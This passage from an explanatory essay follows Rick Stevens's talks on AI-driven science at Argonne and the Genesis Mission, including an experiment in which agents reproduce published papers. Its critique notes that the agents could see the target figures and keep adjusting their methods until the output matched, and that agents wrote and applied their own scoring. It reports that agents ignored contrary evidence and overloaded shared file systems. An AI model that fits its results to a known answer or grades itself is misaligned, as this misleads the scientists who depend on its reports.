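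In his abstract for ISC High Performance, Stevens wrote that tools like this would let small teams take on more complex investigations, but would also make science more capital-intensive, with resources going to the groups that turn AI into results most effectively. Laboratories with large computers would presumably benefit.

He then showed why he didn't yet trust such an assistant. He had asked GPT-4 for a Python program to solve the drift-diffusion equations, which describe how charge moves through a semiconductor. In one dimension, the current carried by electrons is

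J = qμnE + qD(dn/dx),

where q is the size of an electron's charge, n is the density of electrons and E is the electric field. The first term is drift, the movement that the field causes, and depends on the electrons' mobility, μ. The second is diffusion, the spread of electrons from crowded regions to emptier ones, at a rate set by D. GPT-4's program ran and gave answers. Stevens asked who could check them, and how many people it would take.

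A program with a wrong sign or an unsuitable numerical method can still produce smooth, plausible curves. Specialists know how to test for such errors. For example, drift and diffusion cancel exactly in a device at equilibrium, so the program should report no current. A scientist from another field might not think of that test, and an assistant that works day and night could write programs faster than specialists can check them. Stevens was happy to use AI for code he could read. "I do almost no coding these days without using AI as a helper," he told the User Forum in September, according to AIwire's *Argonne’s HPC/AI User Forum Wrap Up*.

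Argonne has since worked on the problem. Cappello, Madireddy and colleagues (2025), in *EAIRA*, a paper with Stevens as its last author, propose four ways to evaluate models as research assistants:

- Multiple-choice questions test what a model knows. They are quick to run but reveal little about how well it reasons.
- Open questions call for longer answers or working code.
- In "lab-style" experiments, researchers give a model tasks from a real research problem and study in detail how it does.
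- In "field-style" experiments, they collect large numbers of scientists' everyday exchanges with models and look for patterns of failure.

The two kinds of experiment are the most useful addition, because they come closest to the work Stevens had in mind. But a good score only means a model is usually right. A scientist with one new program still has to find out whether it is right, and Cappello and colleagues name confidence in individual results as a problem the field must solve.

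Automatic checks help only if they test the right thing. insideHPC's *Code Conversion, Reasoning, Visualization and Other LLMs for Science at Argonne* (2025) describes ChatVis, a tool that has a language model write a script for a scientific image and revise it until it runs. GPT-4's drift-diffusion program already ran, so this kind of check would not have helped. Lockwood describes a better approach from another talk at ISC 2024, by Frank Noé of Microsoft Research. A generative model proposes molecular structures, and a physics-based model then calculates how likely each one is. This works wherever scientists can test an answer independently with much less effort than it took to find. In later talks, Stevens assigns some of the checking to AI agents, which go through published papers.

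### Misuse and harm to society

Stevens described three kinds of risk in these years, including unreliable results and misuse. On misuse, he warned in his Senate testimony that "a small group working in secret", with powerful enough AI tools, could develop a new chemical, biological or cyber threat. In the slides for the advisory committee, he called powerful AI in the hands of "bad actors" a "new type of asymmetric threat", meaning that a weak attacker could greatly harm a much stronger opponent. He said the danger might grow quickly because more than 600,000 language models were already in circulation, and better data and cheaper designs were making smaller models as capable as larger ones. A group that could not afford a trillion-parameter model might therefore be able to use a smaller one.

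The third kind was harm to society: disinformation and deepfakes, surveillance, manipulation of people's behaviour, discrimination and market manipulation. The slide that lists these harms also lists five security risks: autonomous weapons, new biological agents, nuclear proliferation, new approaches to chemical weapons and faster cyberwarfare. It comes from the 2023 set by Stevens and five colleagues from other laboratories, one of whom, Jason Pruet of Los Alamos, presented that set to another advisory committee. Stevens reused the list under his own name in May 2024, but placed it among the backup slides after the main presentation.

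The list leaves out a social risk that directly affects scientists. Carter and colleagues expected that AI might eliminate many of today's entry-level research jobs. Losing those jobs could also make the checking problem worse, because most specialists learn to recognise a wrong answer by doing junior work.

The only risk that AIwire's report on the ISC talk covers is unreliable results. It omits misuse and harm to society, though Stevens may have left them out too, as he had only fifteen minutes. The report also presents the trend towards smaller models purely as good news, a way to avoid the cost of training, whereas Stevens's slides list it under the heading "The AI risk landscape could change quickly". Both readings are correct. The report ends by thanking initiatives like FASST for "working hard" on trust, when FASST was still mostly a plan that needed funding.

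### Risk as a reason to fund FASST

In his case for the programme, Stevens gave five reasons why the department should lead in AI, two of which concerned risk. He argued that regulators would need expertise independent of the companies, which the department could supply as a "trusted neutral party", and that the threat from bad actors required new ideas about managing risk. But in the same presentation he complained that the US government had concentrated on mitigating AI's risks instead of investing to exploit its advantages. In September he made the same complaint about "many governments".

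These positions are compatible if the best protection against dangerous AI is a government that has powerful AI of its own. Stevens seems to have believed this, but the department did not obviously need to train ten frontier models a year to find out whether a company's model could help someone build a weapon. It needed access to the model and people who understand weapons. It already had the people, and the president had already directed it to develop tests for this in his executive order of October 2023. Training its own frontier models would also make the department less neutral, because it would be judging the risks of a technology it was racing to build.

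Lockwood understood Stevens to be asking for $25 billion. In *Frontier AI for Science, Security and Technology*, his slides for the September forum, Stevens cited a bill by Senators Manchin and Murkowski that would have given the department $12 billion over five years. He hoped for 12 updated foundation models, 60 applications, 20,000 users and 1,000 exaflops of low-precision computing by 2030. Argonne's planned Solstice and Equinox systems would together provide about a quarter of that computing power.

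FASST did not outlast the Biden administration. Lockwood records that the Genesis Mission replaced it, but much of the plan seems to have survived. Zhang (2025), in *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*, reports that the first $320 million of Genesis awards included some that the department had opened to applicants in 2024. By July 2026 the White House was promising contributions from more than 15 agencies (*Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission*, 2026).

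## The talks of 2025 and 2026: superintelligence, agents and reproduced papers

Stevens opened TPC25 in July 2025 with a talk called "Reinventing Discovery: Accelerating Science in the Age of Artificial Super-Intelligence". Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody had built it, but Stevens thought progress was fast enough to justify planning for it. According to AIwire, his evidence included the gold-medal scores that reasoning models had just reached on the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year earlier he had wanted an assistant that would carry out a scientist's instructions, but he now described the best models as partners that could help choose research questions.

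He also described testing OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports. He gave it one image from a colleague's slide and a couple of lines of instructions, and ten minutes later he had an 18-page review article, he recounts in BigDATAwire's *TPC25 Provides Glimpse at Future of AI-Powered Science* (2025). Neither site mentions whether a chemist checked the article. Checking it would have taken much longer than writing it, a problem Stevens had raised in 2024 about GPT-4's semiconductor program.

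### Amdahl's law

In his abstract for the SC25 workshop, Stevens compares the effect of AI on research to Amdahl's law, a rule about parallel computers from the 1960s. If a fraction p of a job's time can go s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job goes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Take a project of 100 weeks, half of it spent on reading, programming and analysis and half on making and measuring samples. If AI does the first half 100 times faster, those 50 weeks shrink to half a week. The project still takes 50.5 weeks, so it goes only about twice as fast.

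| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall gain if AI is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Half | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| Nine tenths | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the first two rows, once AI is ten times faster than a person, improving it further makes almost no difference, but faster laboratories would still help. If the team in the example also doubled the speed of its laboratory work, the project would take 25.5 weeks. Stevens names chemistry, fabrication and field observation as the slow steps, and argues that they will force "a strategic rebalancing of the entire research pipeline". His argument usefully corrects the title of his own talk and supports spending on laboratories as well as computers.

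The law treats the slow part as fixed, which may be too pessimistic. AI could reduce the number of experiments a project needs by choosing them better, as in the "flipped scientific method" of 2019. Stevens also told TPC25 that he expected AI-controlled robots to carry out experiments with little human help. But AI that produces hypotheses quickly could lengthen the queue for the laboratory. The abstract gives no figures for how scientists divide their time, so the analogy can't be used to predict how much faster science will go.

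### Two to four GPUs per scientist

Stevens estimated at TPC25 that an AI assistant working about 100 times faster than a person would need two to four GPUs per scientist. For the 40,000 scientists and engineers he counts at the Department of Energy, that is 80,000 to 160,000 GPUs. Argonne's planned Solstice and Equinox systems would together have 110,000, so the estimate is in the range of what the department hopes to build. Running the assistants would, however, leave little capacity for training models.

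Powering the chips is a bigger commitment. *ISC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) lists the power of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, as 700 watts. At that rate, the chips alone would draw 56 to 112 megawatts, compared with the 20 megawatts Stevens and White planned in 2010 for an entire exascale machine.

The figure makes sense only as an average share of a common pool. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory. One copy needs at least 13 H100s, and many scientists would have to use it at once.

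Stevens compared data centres, which now turn electricity into "cognitive labor", to the steam engines of the Industrial Revolution, which turned heat into mechanical work. He then asked, "what should the goals of an engine able to produce such output be?"

He left the question for his audience to answer. The SC25 abstract lists "embedding human values in autonomous goal setting" as a topic, so he was apparently thinking of systems that choose some of their own research goals. Even without such systems, the question matters to anyone who sets a target for scientific output, because a laboratory that asks only for more papers will probably get more of the kind that AI can most easily produce.

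Stevens also asked what relationship scientists should have with this engine. His Argonne colleague Ian Foster was blunter at the same conference, saying that laboratories would run many more experiments and simulations and that "we probably are going to require fewer people".

### The models that had not come

The company that produced TPC25 owns both AIwire and BigDATAwire, but their reports of the talk differ. AIwire follows the talk closely and gives the GPU estimate. BigDATAwire opens with the idea of one scientist directing 1,000 agents, each with an IQ of 140. Unlike AIwire, it also reports that Stevens and other members of the consortium had expected models with 20 to 30 trillion parameters by then, and that those models had not appeared.

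AIwire instead reports Stevens's enthusiasm for Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. He called it the first open model with a trillion parameters. That was a milestone for the Trillion Parameter Consortium, but Kimi K2 was a different kind of model from the one the consortium's founders had planned, because it uses only about 32 billion of its parameters for each token. By Stevens's formula, training it takes roughly a thirtieth of the computing that a model using all trillion parameters would need on the same data.

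Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, told the conference that going from one trillion parameters to 20 trillion would take several thousand times as much computing. The usual rule gives a lower figure of 400 times, from 20 times the parameters and 20 times the training data. Even that increase would lengthen the training run that Stevens had estimated at several months on a 10-exaflop machine to about 150 years. Matsuoka preferred a group of specialised models that divide the work.

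BigDATAwire concluded that the prospect of spectacular discoveries had "dimmed a bit" and that agents which speed up existing work had taken its place. The conclusion about discoveries was premature, at least in mathematics, but the one about agents describes Stevens's following year well.

### The Genesis Mission

By 2026 Stevens was deputy director of the Genesis Mission, and Brian Spears of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was its technical director, according to the laboratory's slides (LLNL, 2026). Zhang reports that the mission aims to double scientific productivity within a decade. By Amdahl's law, if the slow steps stay as they are, AI has to take over work that fills at least half the time in a typical project, and do it almost instantly.

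Stevens has compared the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, in GovCIO Media & Research's *Inside DOE's Genesis Mission to Power AI-Driven Science*. The comparison is weaker on goals, because the Manhattan Project had to produce a bomb and its success was obvious, while scientific productivity has no agreed measure. *Picking the right challenges for Genesis Mission*, an assessment by the Washington think tank IFP, urges the department to simplify its goals and choose challenges with measurable outcomes.

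Lockwood is harsher, calling the mission "a largely unfunded mandate to jam AI into scientific discovery". He had heard that the first call, worth $293 million, drew 10,000 proposals. That would be about $29,000 each, or by his reckoning one GPU per team. In July 2026 the White House announced more than $5 billion, which partly addresses the complaint about money but not the one about clarity.

The mission also differs from Stevens's 2024 request that the department train about ten frontier models a year. The Livermore slides describe a system of agents and models that combines the best industry models with the department's own expertise, which is closer to what Lockwood recommended at the time.

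It also makes the laboratories depend on a few companies and on the rules those companies must follow. Lockwood recounts that in June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's most powerful models. In an international consortium like TPC, such a rule could cut some members off from tools that others use every day.

### Agents that repeat published work

Argonne National Laboratory (2026) lists a talk by Stevens at TPC26 on June 1, "Agentic Science and the DOE Genesis Mission". Argonne also lists a press article from two days later, "Can AI Agents Replicate Science? Argonne's Rick Stevens Puts Them to the Test", so he probably discussed that experiment in his Baltimore talk. The fullest public account of the experiment is Stevens (2026), *Building the Future of AI*, the transcript of a talk at an OpenAI event.

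Stevens wanted to know how the Genesis Mission should divide its money among people, tokens, machines, laboratories and data. To find out, he had agents redo the work in published papers, an exercise he also gives graduate students. The agents downloaded the openly available papers from the department's ten Office of Science laboratories, about 100,000 of the 250,000 published since 2000. They set aside the papers that needed experiments and chose at random from the computational and theoretical ones. Stevens estimated that about a quarter of the department's scientists do computational work and that the papers divide in much the same way. That would leave about 25,000 papers to choose from, a tenth of everything the laboratories published in that period.

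The agents run on OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model work for long periods and use other software. The model can come from OpenAI or a competitor. Stevens gives the main agent about ten papers at a time, and it creates some 20 other agents to share the work.

An agent reads the whole paper, including the results, and makes a plan. It then looks for the data and the original program. If the program is not available, the agent looks for an open equivalent and writes its own only if it finds none. It can run the work on about 20 computing systems, from machines in Stevens's house to Aurora. After the agent has gone through the paper section by section, a scoring agent awards up to ten points for coverage (how much of the paper the agents reproduced) and up to ten for agreement with the published numbers and figures. Stevens asked for a scale of one to ten and let the agents write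 the rubric.

By the time of the talk, the agents had tried to reproduce about 200 papers. The average scores were about 7.5 for coverage and 8 for agreement, though some of Stevens's slides dated from when there were only 67 papers. Only theory papers got perfect scores, and for these the model only had to work through derivations or other analysis. Agents could also reproduce almost any paper with open code, public data and calculations small enough for a workstation. They did worst on papers with proprietary code, closed data or very large calculations.

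In one of Stevens's examples, agents had to reproduce a combustion paper, but their program simulated the wrong kind of flow and the fuel did not ignite. They eventually worked out why, found another version of the code and reproduced the result after a couple of hundred GPU hours.

In the other, the paper was only days old and its supplementary files were missing. The agent emailed the scientists who wrote it and received the files a day later. It still could not reproduce one result, so Stevens suggested that it look for a mistake in the paper. It tried about a hundred possibilities and found an error that reproduced the published figures exactly. The exact match is strong evidence that the agent had found the real mistake. Such a check could be valuable before publication, and Stevens wants journals to make it part of peer review.

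### How much the scores prove

The averages are weaker evidence than the examples because language-model agents did the work, wrote the marking scheme and awarded the marks, and Stevens mentions no check by human specialists. If scientists marked even 30 of the papers without seeing the agents' scores, he would know whether they agree with the scoring agent about what deserves an 8.

The agents could also see the published results. Stevens allowed this deliberately because a student would have the paper too, and it suits his aim of measuring what the work costs. But an agent that can see the target figure can keep adjusting its method until the output matches. Agreement would be more convincing if the agents had to commit to their results before seeing the published ones.

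Reproducing a result with the original data also doesn't show whether the result is true. The Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks*, a project to evaluate agents across the whole research process, includes replication with new data to check whether the original finding holds. In *ReplicationBench*, Ye, Yuan and colleagues (2025) test agents on astrophysics papers in a similar way to Stevens, and describe such tests as a step to take before trusting agents with novel research.

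In new research, agents have no published answer to aim for, so the work depends on how they respond to contrary evidence. Researchers who examined agents' reasoning on scientific tasks in 2026 found that the agents ignored evidence in 68% of the records and revised a belief in response to contrary evidence in only 26%. The pattern was the same whether an agent was running a calculation or testing a hypothesis, and scores based on the final result, such as Stevens's, could not detect it. His best example also fits the finding, because the agent kept trying to reproduce a wrong result and Stevens was the one who suggested that the paper might be wrong. Newer models may do better, but his experiment was not designed to test that.

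### A thousand papers in ten days

Stevens next planned to have agents reproduce 1,000 papers in ten days. He expected Amazon, which sells cloud computing, to pay for it. The run would need 200 to 300 agents, more than 100 billion tokens and about 350 terabytes of data. He thought the agents could reproduce 70 to 85% of the papers. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have reported that the run took place.

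Stevens did not define success in his forecast. An average paper so far scored 7.5 and 8, and he did not say whether that counts as reproduced. His token figure is probably low, as he suspected. He had used about 20 billion tokens on roughly 100 papers, so at that rate 1,000 papers would take about 200 billion. The schedule is also tight. Each agent would have to finish a paper every two or three days, and waiting one day for missing files, as in his example, would use up a tenth of the run.

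The larger estimate is for the whole department. Stevens and his colleagues thought they would need close to 100 trillion tokens a year to make its 40,000 scientists and engineers several times as productive. That is 2.5 billion tokens a year for each person, or about 10 million each working day.

At 200 million tokens a paper, each person's share would be enough to reproduce 12 or 13 papers a year. Stevens guessed that original work takes 10 to 30 times the effort, so a new paper would take 2 to 6 billion tokens. The department's total would then be enough for about 17,000 to 50,000 new papers a year, roughly two to five times the 10,000 or so that its ten science laboratories have published annually since 2000. That range is at least consistent with the twofold and fivefold increases Stevens had mentioned.

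The evidence for them is weak, though. The factor of 10 to 30 is a guess ("We don't really know," he said), and all the data come from papers that needed no experiments. Three quarters of the department's scientists are experimentalists. If AI sped up only the computational quarter of the work, Amdahl's law would limit the overall gain to a third. The true limit is higher, because experimentalists also write programs, analyse data and draft papers, but using more tokens will not speed up physical steps such as growing a sample.

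### Agents on shared machines

Stevens gave his agents access to his own computing accounts, under what he called "proper supervision". By November 2026 many other scientists were running agents on supercomputers, often before the staff had made rules for them. In *SC'26 recap*, Lockwood (2026) counted at least nine sessions on agents in the main programme and found that some of the most advanced computing centres were the least prepared. Some mid-sized centres with less experienced users had more practice.

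He describes a Harvard study in which Zheng and colleagues recorded five times a second which programs were running on login nodes, the shared computers where users prepare their jobs. Agents called file utilities 49 times as often as people did and searched whole directory trees 7.9 times as often. Lockwood's explanation is that the models learned from developers working on laptops and from isolated test machines, where nobody else is waiting for the disk.

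At ISC that June, Lockwood had heard more than once that agents could easily crash Lustre, a file system that many supercomputers use. Support staff can phone a careless user, but not an agent. Lockwood works for VAST Data, a storage company that benefits if centres decide their file systems are inadequate, but the Harvard counts don't depend on his view.

In his estimates, Stevens counts tokens, processor hours and terabytes, but not the number of small requests to a shared file system. If the Harvard ratio held for each agent, the 300 agents in his ten-day run would call file utilities as often as nearly 15,000 people.

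Computing centres are still working out how to handle agents. In May, a member of a mailing list for people who build computing clusters asked how others were dealing with the risks. Eadline (2026), in *HPC meets agentic AI tools, any advice / thoughts?*, replied by recommending TPC26. Purdue University's computing centre has a more specific approach, which Lentner (2026), in *Hello Computer*, describes as "Proactive engagement, not prohibition". The centre gives every agent instructions about the cluster before it starts work, and provides purpose-built tools for common tasks. Lentner's working hypothesis is that agents are "mostly harmless" if the centre controls what they know about the machine.

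That approach may suit agents better than people, since agents, unlike many people, read the documentation. At ISC, James Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University went further and asked what a supercomputer designed for AI users would look like. Lockwood thinks such a machine could do without the terminals and job scripts that exist for people's convenience, and perhaps without a conventional file system.
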